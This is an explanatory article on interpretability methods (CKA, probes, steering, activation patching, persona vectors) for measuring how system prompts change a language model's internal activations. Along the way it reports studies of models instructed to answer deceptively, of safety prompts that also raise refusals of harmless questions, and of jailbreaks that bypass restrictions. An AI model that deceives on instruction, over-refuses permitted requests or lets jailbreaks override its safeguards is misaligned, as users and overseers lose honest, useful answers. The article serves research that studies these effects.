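# What system prompts and context documents change inside a language model, and how well those changes predict its answers

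## What does it mean to measure a prompt's effect inside a model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next word or word-piece from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Companies that build products on such a model usually control it with a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message and that the user may never see, such as "You are a cautious financial adviser" or "Reply only in French". Other text in the input can also shape the answer, such as a contract the user pastes into the chat or a page a search tool returns. A context document is any such text apart from the question itself, whether or not it gives instructions.

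The usual way to find out what a prompt does is to compare a model's answers with and without it. Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can also record and compare the numbers it computes as it produces an answer. This comparison might reveal a problem before the model has produced a word, explain why an answer changed, or show something the answer omits. Most of the research uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, because outsiders cannot record these numbers in the leading commercial systems.

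### One question, two runs

We can send a chat model the question "Should I put my savings into one company's shares?" twice, once alone and once after the system prompt about the cautious adviser.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token in a fixed table. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The 17 open-weight models studied in *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) have between 18 and 80 layers. Each layer computes an update from a token's vector and adds it to that vector. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) describes this process as incremental refinement. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Its values at each token and layer are called activations, as are the intermediate numbers inside a layer.

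A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens. For each token, the model computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds a mixture of their contents, in those proportions, to the token's vector. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a system prompt can affect all the text that follows it. In the second run, the word "savings" starts from the same entry in the table as in the first. After one layer, its vector can contain information from "cautious" and "adviser", and after a few more, the vectors of the words around it have changed too.

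To predict the next token, the model takes the last token's vector after the final layer, normalises it and multiplies it by what *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) calls the unembedding matrix. This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and selects a token. Adding a system prompt might change the first word of an answer from "It", as in "It depends", to "No". Researchers can also apply the same normalisation and multiplication to a vector from a middle layer to see which tokens score highest at that point, a technique they call the logit lens.

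The model's weights, the parameters learned in training, are the same in both runs, and only the activations differ. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models of this kind, two different prompts almost surely give different last-token vectors. The proof treats the distance between the two vectors as a function of the weights. Because this function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialization has zero probability of hitting. It is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. Ordinary training does not move the weights into the set where the distance is zero.

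A search for counterexamples compared 100,000 prompts in about five billion pairs and found no two with the same last-token vector in any model or layer examined. Vectors counted as the same if they were within 0.000001 of each other. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round, and an adversary could build a collision (two prompts with the same vector) by hand. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result to the model's output probabilities, with the same caveat about rounding.

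Any system prompt therefore changes a model's internal state, as would a single different word. Researchers need to find out how large the change is, what it is about, and whether the answer depends on it. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images under two different instructions and compared the vectors at the last input token. The normalised squared distance between them was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in the early layers and rose almost steadily with depth, to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. However, distance alone cannot distinguish a change in caution from a change in punctuation.

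### Directions, projections and probes

To interpret a change in a model's activations, researchers need a direction that corresponds to a concept, such as caution. The simplest way to find one is to subtract two averages. They run the model on many prompts that call for caution, record the activation at a chosen layer and token, and take the average. They then do the same with prompts that call for recklessness and subtract the second average from the first. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but in an example with two, if the averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length of 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Persona directions are computed this way from instructions to show a trait or its opposite, and the refusal direction is computed from harmful and harmless requests.

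A projection measures how far an activation lies along a direction. It is calculated by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. Suppose the activation at the end of the savings question is (2, 1) without the system prompt. Its projection onto the caution direction, (0.6, 0.8), is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. With the system prompt, the activation is (1, 3) and the projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0. The prompt has shifted the projection by 1.0 towards caution.

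That figure leaves out most of the change. The activation moved by (−1, 2), which has a squared length of 5, and the shift along the direction accounts for only 1 of the 5. The rest is at right angles to the direction and does not affect the reading. The size of the 1.0 shift is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the projection varies between ordinary questions under a single prompt. It would be very large if the usual spread were 0.1, but well within the ordinary variation if the spread were 5.

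The label on a direction also needs checking, because it comes from the prompts that the researcher chose. Prompts about caution may also be longer or more formal than prompts about recklessness. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) includes such a check, using models that play historical figures. A classifier could separate falsehoods that people in the figure's era believed from other falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy, so the model does represent what the persona would endorse. But the classifier's direction was almost unrelated to the direction that separates true from false statements. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was −0.003, no larger in size than expected for two random directions. It would therefore have been a mistake to interpret a shift along the classifier's direction as a change in what the model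 treats as true.

A classifier of this sort is called a probe. A linear probe learns one weight per coordinate so that the weighted sum separates labelled examples. It is a projection with a cut-off, like the earlier measures, but it is fitted to the labels instead of computed from averages. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can reach high accuracy by memorising word identities, so researchers run control tasks in which they give words random labels. If the probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, its accuracy is not evidence of structure in the model. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) adds that purely observational methods, including its own, cannot establish causation.

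Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without labels. An SAE is a small network that learns to approximate an activation as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by a strength, with only a few strengths above zero at a time. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) defines the strengths as z = f(W_e h + b_e) for an activation h, and the reconstruction as g(W_d z + b_d), where z has many more entries than h. Each entry of z is a feature. After training, researchers name each feature based on the passages on which it is most active, so the name is a hypothesis. Often another language model writes the description, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler had one describe 36,864 features of a small model.

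### Interventions

The methods so far only observe a run. To find out whether a change matters, researchers must alter the activations during the run. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activation. To remove a direction, they subtract the activation's projection along it. They can also reset the projection to the value it had without the prompt. In the two-coordinate example, these operations give the following results.

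| State | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| With system prompt | (1, 3) | 3.0 |
| No system prompt, steered by +1.0 | (2.6, 1.8) | 3.0 |
| With system prompt, direction removed | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.0 |
| With system prompt, reading set back to 2.0 | (0.4, 2.2) | 2.0 |

Steering reproduces the reading that the system prompt produced, but not the rest of the model's internal state. If the steered model sounds cautious, this shows that the direction can produce caution, but not that the system prompt produced it through that direction. A more direct test is to keep the system prompt and reset the reading to its value without the prompt, because this undoes one part of the prompt's effect and leaves the rest in place.

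Activation patching copies whole activations from one run into another. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one layer's output with the saved version, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". The two sentences differ only in the landmark, so any effect comes from activations that carry the landmark or something that depends on it. To study a system prompt, the researcher saves activations from a run with the prompt and inserts them into one without it, or the reverse.

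The direction of copying matters. Inserting with-prompt activations into the run without the prompt tests whether they are sufficient to produce the prompt's effect. Inserting no-prompt activations into the run with the prompt tests whether the activations they replace are necessary for the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If an effect needs two components at once, inserting only one of them won't produce it, even though replacing either one removes it. If each component is enough by itself, inserting one produces the effect, but the effect survives when only one is replaced. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results also depend on the details of the method, and recommends comparison prompts that resemble the model's normal input.

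### Encoding, restructuring and mediation

Reports on the inside of a model can make three different claims about a prompt, and each needs its own evidence.

Encoding means that information about the prompt can be recovered from the activations. The evidence is a probe that succeeds on examples it was not fitted to and fails on a control task. Restructuring means that the prompt changes how the activations of different tokens relate to one another. The evidence is a similarity measure, which scores how alike two sets of activations are in their internal pattern, and how much that score varies when the prompt stays the same. Mediation means that the prompt affects the answer through the measured change. Supporting this claim requires an intervention on that change and a control intervention of similar size elsewhere.

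Encoding is the least demanding of these, and it can occur without restructuring. Usama and Chang trained probes to tell which of five categories of system prompt was active. Across 14 models, the probes averaged 97.8% accuracy and stayed above 85% at every layer, compared with 21% for guessing. Yet their similarity measure fell clearly below its baseline only at some layers. The 1,900 examples came from only 19 prompts, so a probe could score well by recognising individual wordings unless whole prompts were kept out of its training. But the two measurements can also differ for a simple reason. If a prompt added the same vector to every token, a probe would detect it, but the distances between tokens would not change.

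A prompt that only shifts activations uniformly, leaving their pattern unchanged, can still affect the answer. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested how complicated a transformation is needed to turn the activations under one instruction into those under another. They compared inputs with one another, not tokens within an input, but in both cases adding a constant vector leaves all distances unchanged. Such a shift explained the largest share of the difference between instructions. When they applied it at a single layer during a run under the first instruction, the output moved substantially towards what the second instruction specified. Transformations that also rearranged the pattern did better.

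A changed pattern also does not show that the answer depends on it. Later layers may not use the change, or the prompt may affect the answer by another route, since every later layer can attend to the system prompt's tokens again. Usama and Chang therefore added a patching test. They took the five layers that a prompt had changed most and the five it had changed least, and replaced the activations in each group with those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of 17 models, replacing the most-changed layers had the larger effect on the share of output lines that look like code, measured on ten programming questions per model. This is fair evidence that those layers mediate the prompt's effect on coding format, but it is not direct evidence about tone or refusal. Patching also locates an effect in particular layers without identifying which property of their activations carries it.

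Several experiments show that encoding does not imply mediation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split a probe for truth into SAE features and ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, then by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features shared by both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller in the robustness checks, which averaged 10.5% and 5.9% over five resamplings. Almost all the flips were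 from "True" to "False", so removing features biased the model's answers without making it more honest.

In a small transformer that completes bracket sequences, the correct mechanism is known in advance. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could read three variables from it: nesting depth, a distance, and which open bracket must close next. Removing the depth and distance information barely affected performance, but blocking the attention link that supplies the next bracket to close made performance collapse.

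An activation can also influence a model's answer when a probe can read little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes this in image models that count objects. At middle layers, patches of the image influenced the count even though a probe could barely read the count from them. At the final layer, a probe could read the count well from the same patches, but they no longer influenced it. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that an activation has no effect on the answer.

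### What a reading might predict

"The internal state predicts the model's behaviour" can mean several things, and success at one of them says little about the others.

The text of the prompt is the easiest thing to predict from activations. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that tries candidate tokens at each position in turn and keeps the one whose activation matches the stored one. Given the activations at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly. This is a privacy concern, because anyone who stores the activations in effect stores the user's text. But being able to recover a prompt from activations doesn't mean we can predict what the model will do with it.

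Measurements inside a model can also be used to predict its average behaviour. Usama and Chang compared how many layers the prompts changed in each model with how much that model's outputs differed from prompt to prompt, and found a rank correlation of 0.761 across 17 models. Because each model contributes only one data point, the correlation shows which models tend to vary their output more, but can't be used to predict how a given model will answer a given question.

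Predicting single answers is harder than predicting the average change. If a system prompt raises refusals from 10 in 100 questions to 30, a reading of the model's activations that rises by the same amount on every question could match the average exactly, but it would not show which questions the model now refuses. To predict single answers, a reading must vary across questions as the model's responses do. It should also beat a forecast from the text alone, since a person who has seen the system prompt and the question can often guess the answer. Tiwari and colleagues cite earlier work by Long and colleagues in which probes could predict whether a model was about to answer "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions.

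Finally, a reading might pick up information that the answer leaves out. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe's prediction of which of two events causes the other with the model's own "Yes" or "No" from the same run. It reports that models can encode the causal direction while their answers fail to express it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, with instructions to think about a concept while writing an unrelated sentence. The model represented the concept above baseline in its middle layers, but the signal had faded by the final layer, where the model selects its words. The experimenters could recognise the concept because they had chosen it. With an ordinary prompt, nobody has set the right answer beforehand, so a reading that disagrees with the model's output may reflect information missing from that output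 or may be wrong.

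## How much does a system prompt change the computation?

To look for restructuring, Usama and Chang gave 17 open-weight models from eight families the same 100 questions, which covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and instruction following. They ran each question once without a system prompt and once with each of 20 system prompts, for 2,100 runs per model. The system prompts were at most two sentences long and fell into five categories of four.

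The researchers conclude that a system prompt changes particular layers, depending on the instruction and the model, rather than only the first and last few layers or every layer about equally. They also claim that a model reliably registers a safety instruction but does not deeply act on it, which would explain why users can so often talk models out of such instructions. The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good. The safety claim is much weaker because it depends on a measure that ignores one of the most likely ways for a safety prompt to work.

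### Centred kernel alignment

The measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Take one question and one layer, and put the activations of the question's tokens into a table X, with one row per token and one column per coordinate. Make a second table, Y, from the run with the system prompt. The rows must match, so the comparison can only use tokens that appear in both inputs. Then subtract from each column its own average, which is the "centring" in the name, and compute

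CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ means squaring every entry of a table, adding the squares and taking the square root.

The formula compares how the tokens relate to one another in the two runs. For each run, the dot products between all pairs of centred token vectors form a table, and CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is 1 if the prompt leaves the pattern of relations unchanged, apart from overall scale, and 0 if the two patterns have nothing in common.

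Usama and Chang average CKA over the 100 questions and define a prompt's penetration as the share of layers where the average falls below 0.95. In LLaMA-3.1-70B, penetration was 81.5% for persona prompts, or about 65 of the model's 80 layers, and 9.1% for safety prompts, or about 7 layers.

To justify the cut-off of 0.95, the paper compares it with the score for identical prompts, which averages 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The paper puts the cut-off about 300 standard deviations below that average, but its own figures give (0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003, or about 16, which is still far outside the noise. Any added text changes the activations somewhat, so the minimal category, which shows the effect of a trivial instruction such as "Respond to the user", is a more useful baseline.

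CKA also tends to be too high when there are few tokens and many coordinates. For two unrelated sets of 20 random vectors with 4,096 coordinates each, the formula gives about 0.995, because random vectors in so many dimensions are all almost equally far apart. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which makes the bias smaller. The bias should affect every prompt similarly within one model, so it is a bigger problem for comparing models of different widths than for comparing prompts. Usama and Chang cite work by Murphy and colleagues on correcting the bias, but give the uncorrected formula.

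### Differences between prompts

The averages for the 14 smaller models, which have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, differ greatly by category.

| Category | Example | Penetration (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A Shakespearean actor who answers in iambic pentameter | 50.3% ± 19.5% |
| Format | Answer only in bullet points | 44.5% ± 14.2% |
| Domain | A lawyer specialising in US constitutional law | 26.2% ± 24.5% |
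| Safety | Refuse requests about violence, hacking or illegal activities | 7.3% ± 9.2% |
| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% ± 9.7% |

Persona prompts also had higher penetration than safety prompts in the larger models. In Qwen-2.5-72B, penetration was 33.0% for persona prompts and 5.1% for safety prompts.

The persona prompts specify how to write as well as which character to take on, so their high penetration doesn't show that taking on a character in itself changes a model deeply. One instructs the model to write only code, another to use iambic pentameter, and a third to explain everything simply. The fourth, the "grumpy old man who hates technology", has no explicit instruction about form but implies a tone. The prompts in the domain category are also personas (a cardiologist, a lawyer, a physics professor and a chef), but they don't specify a style, and their average penetration is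 about half as large. Within the persona category, the actor had the highest penetration at 61.2%, followed by the programmer at 54.5%, the old man at 47.8% and the kindergarten teacher at 36.2%. Usama and Chang suggest that penetration grows with the distance between the requested style and the model's usual one, which fits the figures better than the idea that the persona itself matters.

They also argue that prompt length doesn't explain the ranking, since safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and persona prompts 13.8. That comparison is persuasive for those two categories, but their statistical test of length is not. Its result (a rank correlation of 0.400, p = 0.505) is what a test on only five category averages would give, and five points are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

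The gap between safety and minimal prompts is small and was not significant in a paired test, but the two could still have different effects, especially since models vary so widely. One of the four minimal prompts is an empty string. If its penetration was zero, the other three averaged about 6.5%, even closer to the safety figure. The safety category also includes an odd prompt, "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely."

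### Differences between models

Overall penetration ranges from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Size alone does not explain the range. In the Qwen 2.5 family, penetration rises from 3.6% at 1.5 billion parameters to 18.8% at 14 billion, but only to 20.1% at 72 billion. Gemma-2 has almost the same penetration at 2 billion parameters (46.2%) as at 9 billion (45.2%), while the earlier Gemma-1 has 33.3% at the same 2 billion size.

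In the LLaMA family, measured penetration is 35.7%, 59.4% and 64.2% for models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Usama and Chang describe this as growth with scale, but differences in training could account for some of the increase. The 3-billion model belongs to a later release than the other two, and the 8-billion model is Nemotron-Nano, which Nvidia trained further. The models also format their inputs differently. If a model's template inserts a default system message when the developer provides none, its "no prompt" runs actually contain one, which could lower its measured penetration.

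The overall figures may also not follow the method section, which defines a model's penetration as the average over its 20 prompts. For all 14 smaller models, the published figure corresponds to a whole number of layers, such as 1 of 28 or 22 of 32, which suggests that Usama and Chang averaged CKA over the prompts before applying the cut-off. If so, a few disruptive prompts could pull a layer below 0.95 even though most prompts barely affect it, and the 68.8% for OLMo-2-7B would not be the share of layers that a typical prompt changes. The two ways of averaging could also explain why the 14 models' figures have a mean of 33.3%, while the five category averages have a mean of 26.6%.

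Models also differ in where the change occurs. CKA falls most steeply in the first 6% of the layers in Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, and in the last 6% in Phi-3.5, Gemma-2, OLMo-2 and the Qwen models below 72 billion parameters. But the layer where CKA falls most steeply is not necessarily the one that best represents the content of the prompt. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared a model's pattern of similarities between personality traits, at each layer, with the pattern that people perceive. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the two patterns matched best at layer 20 of 28, whether the prompt named a trait, a character or both. CKA in the same model falls most steeply several layers later, plausibly because the last layers turn the persona into particular words, which changes the activations a great deal without adding much information about the persona.

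### Changes that CKA does not register

Centring makes CKA insensitive to adding the same vector to every token's activations. Suppose a question's two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a system prompt adds (0, 3) to both. The new activations are (1, 3) and (−1, 3). Their average is (0, 3), and subtracting it gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0) again. YᵀX, XᵀX and YᵀY are then all the same table, whose only non-zero entry is 2, so CKA = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1. But each token's projection onto the direction (0, 1) has moved from 0 to 3. If that direction represented a tendency to refuse, the prompt could make a compliant model refuse even though the layer's penetration would be zero.

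With two tokens, CKA is always 1 because there is only one distance between them. CKA can also stay at 1 with more tokens. The next table uses four, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and shows that some changes lower CKA.

| Effect of the prompt on the four tokens | CKA | Change in average projection onto (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds (0, 3) to each | 1 | +3 |
| Adds (0, −3) to each | 1 | −3 |
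| Doubles the first coordinate of each | 0.86 | 0 |
| Doubles the first coordinate and adds (0, 3) | 0.86 | +3 |

CKA also ignores rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. This helps when comparing two different networks, because their coordinates have no common meaning. Here both runs use the same network and coordinates, so a shift or rotation that CKA ignores can affect later layers. Usama and Chang treat this insensitivity as an advantage because it removes incidental differences between runs.

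Cheng and Kriegeskorte offer indirect evidence of how much of a prompt's effect consists of changes like these. They fitted five increasingly flexible kinds of transformation from the activations under one instruction to those under another, and measured how much more each one explained on inputs not used for fitting. In the formulas, a and b are vectors, c is a number, Q is a rotation or reflection, D stretches each axis separately and M is any matrix.

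| Transformation of an activation x | Formula | Rank by variance explained | Can it lower CKA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | x + b | 1 | No |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | 3 | No |
| Rotation and separate scaling of each axis | b + (x − a)QD | 4–5 | Yes |
| General linear mixing | b + (x − a)M | 2 | Yes |
| Nonlinear change | b + g(x − a) | 4–5 | Yes |

The shift ranked first in every comparison of instructions, and it can change the output substantially by itself. General linear mixing was the first transformation to come close to reproducing the new pattern of distances between inputs. These results suggest that CKA misses a large, influential part of what a prompt does but detects another part that also matters. The comparison with system prompts is loose, since the instructions were questions such as "What emotion does this text express?", and the distances were between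 texts, not tokens.

The problem is clearer with steering, which Usama and Chang recommend as a deeper form of control than a system prompt. They predict that it would produce higher penetration than any wording of the prompt. But steering usually adds the same vector to every token's representation, which leaves CKA at exactly 1 in the layer where it is applied, however much the output changes. CKA could fall in later layers, because their computation is nonlinear, but it may not.

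Their checks with other measures don't remove this concern. CKA correlates at 0.9924 with Procrustes distance, which in its usual form also ignores shifts and rotations. They also found that larger changes in the activations go with higher penetration, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.95 within each model, but they computed the size of the change after centring. The only measure sensitive to a shared shift is the cosine similarity between the uncentred activations, which had a correlation of only 0.0293 with CKA. Usama and Chang consider this unsurprising, since cosine similarity doesn't capture relations between tokens. The low correlation also means that the raw activations change in ways CKA doesn't measure. A breakdown of the cosine results by type of prompt could have shown whether safety prompts cause large shifts.

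### Does a model act on a safety prompt?

Usama and Chang's evidence that the models register safety instructions is a probe that identifies the prompt's category with an average accuracy of 97.8%. They trained it on the difference between the activations with and without the prompt. Even a probe that only recognises individual wordings can succeed on these differences only if each wording moves the activations in a consistent direction across questions. The probe's success is therefore consistent with safety prompts causing a systematic shift that CKA discards, but it does not show how large the shift is or whether it affects the answer.

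The questions also make the low penetration of safety prompts hard to interpret. The paper describes them as general questions without listing them, and nothing in its description suggests that they include harmful requests. A model that perfectly followed an instruction to refuse requests about hacking would still answer as it normally does when a user asks for a fact or a poem. The persona and format prompts apply to every question. We would therefore expect low penetration for safety prompts whether the model obeys them or ignores them. Telling these cases apart would require measuring the same prompts on requests that they forbid.

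Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, did use such requests. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless "How to" questions, paired by verb, such as disposing of evidence and disposing of recyclable materials. They put the questions to eight chat models of about seven billion parameters, with and without three safety prompts, and sampled 20 responses to each question. For Orca-2, the share of harmful questions that got a compliant response fell from 54% to 2% with the safety prompt that Meta published for LLaMA-2. For OpenChat-3.5, it fell from 67% to 12%. A shorter prompt had a weaker effect on Mistral-Instruct-v0.1, where compliance fell only from 65% to 55%. So a few sentences about safety can greatly change a model's behaviour when they are relevant to the question, although the effect depends on the model and the wording.

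Zheng and colleagues also examined the activation of the last input token at the top layer. Harmful and harmless questions were already well separated there without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably improve the separation. The prompts moved the activations for both kinds of question in similar directions, usually partly towards more refusal. The models also refused more harmless questions with a safety prompt. LLaMA-2-chat refused 21% of them, up from 4%.

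Centring removes this sort of change, but the movement here was common to different questions at their last token, whereas CKA removes movement common to the tokens within one question. A prompt could cause one without the other. Zheng and colleagues also looked only at the top layer, so their results don't contradict the idea that safety prompts mainly act late in the model. But the results do show that a nearly unchanged pattern doesn't necessarily mean a weak effect on behaviour.

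In one study, researchers replaced the words of a safety prompt with trainable vectors. They trained the vectors to move the model's activations towards refusal for harmful questions and away from it for harmless ones. On a standard set of harmful requests, compliance under the LLaMA-2 prompt fell from 10.3% to 1.4%. This is evidence that a prompt can change refusals through the activations, although training the vectors may have altered other properties too.

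Research on behaviour alone suggests something similar. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for a change in refusals. A model may become better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, or it may lower the level of suspicion at which it refuses. Suppose harmless requests score around 0 for suspicion, harmful ones score around 4, and the model refuses above 3. A prompt that adds 1.5 to every score has the same effect as lowering that threshold by 1.5. The model refuses more requests of both kinds, but the gap between them stays at 4. The study found that system prompts had larger and more consistent effects on the threshold than on the ability to discriminate. Either a shared shift inside the model or a change in how later layers use an unchanged signal would produce this result.

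### Restrictive and permissive prompts

Usama and Chang plotted CKA layer by layer for the three restrictive safety prompts and for the permissive one, then correlated the two profiles. The correlation averaged 0.997 across the 14 smaller models and was 0.998 in both LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. They conclude from this that the two types of instruction use identical computational pathways.

The correlation shows only that CKA falls at the same layers. The measurement compares each prompt with the no-prompt run, never the restrictive prompts with the permissive one. In the table with four tokens, the prompts that add (0, 3) and (0, −3) have identical scores although they push the model in opposite directions. The mathematics in the paper leads to the same conclusion for changes in the pattern itself. If E is the centred change in the activations, Usama and Chang prove that

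1 − CKA ≤ 2‖E‖² / ‖XᵀX‖ + smaller terms

where X is already centred. The terms proportional to E cancel, so for a small change the fall in CKA depends on products of pairs of entries of E. Reversing the sign of every entry leaves these products the same. Two small and exactly opposite changes therefore lower CKA by almost the same amount.

Prompts that act at the same layer can also have unrelated effects there. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* computed directions for 385 personality traits at layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B, and the average cosine similarity between pairs was 0.003. A profile of layers would not show such differences. Correlating the safety profile with the profiles for minimal or persona prompts would also help. If those correlations were nearly as high, the similarity would reflect where a model is sensitive to added text in general.

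The explanation for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions, is therefore still a hypothesis. Usama and Chang measured neither refusals nor responses to jailbreaks, and note that their comparison doesn't cover attacks that use unusual tokens or several rounds of persuasion. Safety prompts may well act through a narrow mechanism that attackers can bypass. The work they cite on a single refusal direction is consistent with this, but low penetration on general questions adds little support.

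### From changed layers to changed answers

The patching test connects CKA to the output more directly. Usama and Chang counted a model as passing if replacing the five layers with the lowest CKA changed the share of code-like lines by over 0.01 more than replacing the five with the highest. In the three largest models, replacing the low-CKA layers changed the share by more than 0.42, while replacing the high-CKA layers changed it by less than 0.03. Only SmolLM2-1.7B failed, and just one of its layers had an average CKA below the cut-off.

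The test covered only coding format, and layer depth may also explain the contrast. If the low-CKA layers are near the output, replacing them removes most of the prompt's influence just before the model selects a token. After a replacement in an early layer, later layers can recover the instruction from the system prompt's tokens. In the many models where CKA falls most steeply at the end, the test may therefore partly compare late layers with early ones. Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B also passed, although their CKA drops early, so depth is less likely to explain the whole contrast. Comparing the low-CKA layers with other layers at similar depth would show whether it does.

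A test can also score the answer's content instead of its form. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares two runs that differ only in whether the system instruction asks for step-by-step reasoning or for the answer alone. The experimenters saved activations from late layers while the model reasoned (layers 27, 29 and 31 in LLaMA-3.1-8B), inserted them one at a time at the last token of the answer-only prompt, and recorded whether the model answered correctly. Because the prompt and the model stayed the same and the software always chose the most probable token, any change in the answer came from the inserted activation. This design tests whether an activation is sufficient for a correct answer, unlike the replacement in Usama and Chang's experiment, which tests whether the prompted activations are necessary for a format.

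The remaining evidence is the correlation of 0.761 between a model's penetration and the diversity of its outputs. Usama and Chang measured diversity as 1 minus the average ROUGE-L score between responses under different prompts. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Diversity ranged from 0.449 to 0.683 and was highest in OLMo-2-7B. It measures how much the wording differs, even if the responses follow their instructions no better. The correlation fell to 0.645 when Usama and Chang left out the format prompts, but they kept the persona prompts, which produced answers in iambic pentameter and answers containing only code. The 17 models are also not independent, since six belong to the Qwen 2.5 family. Models that are better at following instructions might have both higher penetration and more varied outputs, without one causing the other.

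Some of the statistics appear to come from fewer models than the paper states. It reports a correlation of 0.745 with p = 0.009 for the 14 smaller models, but by the usual formula that p-value fits 11 models, and 14 would give about 0.002. The figures without format prompts (0.645, p = 0.032) also fit 11 models, while 14 would give about 0.013. In the comparison of categories, the p-value of 0.010 matches 11 models that all show a difference in the same direction, after correction for ten comparisons. With 14 models it would be about 0.001. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the results, which would be stronger with the full set, but it is unclear which models the category averages include. There appears to be no independent replication that could settle this.

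The correlation of 0.761 compares models, whereas *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) makes a prediction for each system prompt. Inoculation prompting means training a model on unwanted behaviour while a system prompt asks for that behaviour, so that it is less likely to appear without the prompt. Other system prompts can still bring it back. To predict which ones will, the study computes a similarity score for each prompt and layer from the activation at the last token before the response, where the model has processed both the system prompt and the question. It averages this score over one set of questions and measures the behaviour on another, so the two can't match merely because they share the same questions. The averaged score predicts how often a prompt elicits the behaviour, but not which individual questions will elicit it.

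## Can a persona prompt be checked from the inside?

Anyone who writes a persona prompt would want to know whether it makes the chatbot kinder or crueller, preferably before people use it. CKA can't show this because it measures only how much a prompt rearranges the model's activations. Persona directions offer a way to check. Projections onto them follow the traits that a prompt asks for, closely for some and loosely for others. It is less certain that a projection taken before the answer predicts how the chatbot will behave.

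### Making a persona direction

Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 as "persona vectors". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, in *Neural Transparency* (2025). They made directions for empathy, sociality, encouragement, funniness, formality, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily), hallucination (making things up) and toxicity.

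1. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, wrote five pairs of opposed system prompts. One prompt in a pair asked for compassion and deep understanding, the other for detachment and a focus on facts.
2. The same model wrote 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job.
3. Llama answered every question under each of the ten prompts, which gave 400 responses, and the researchers saved its activations.
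4. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rated the empathy of each response from 0 to 100. The researchers kept responses to the empathetic prompts if they scored above 50, and responses to the detached prompts if they scored below 50.
5. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each response, then over the kept responses on each side, and subtracted the detached average from the empathetic one.

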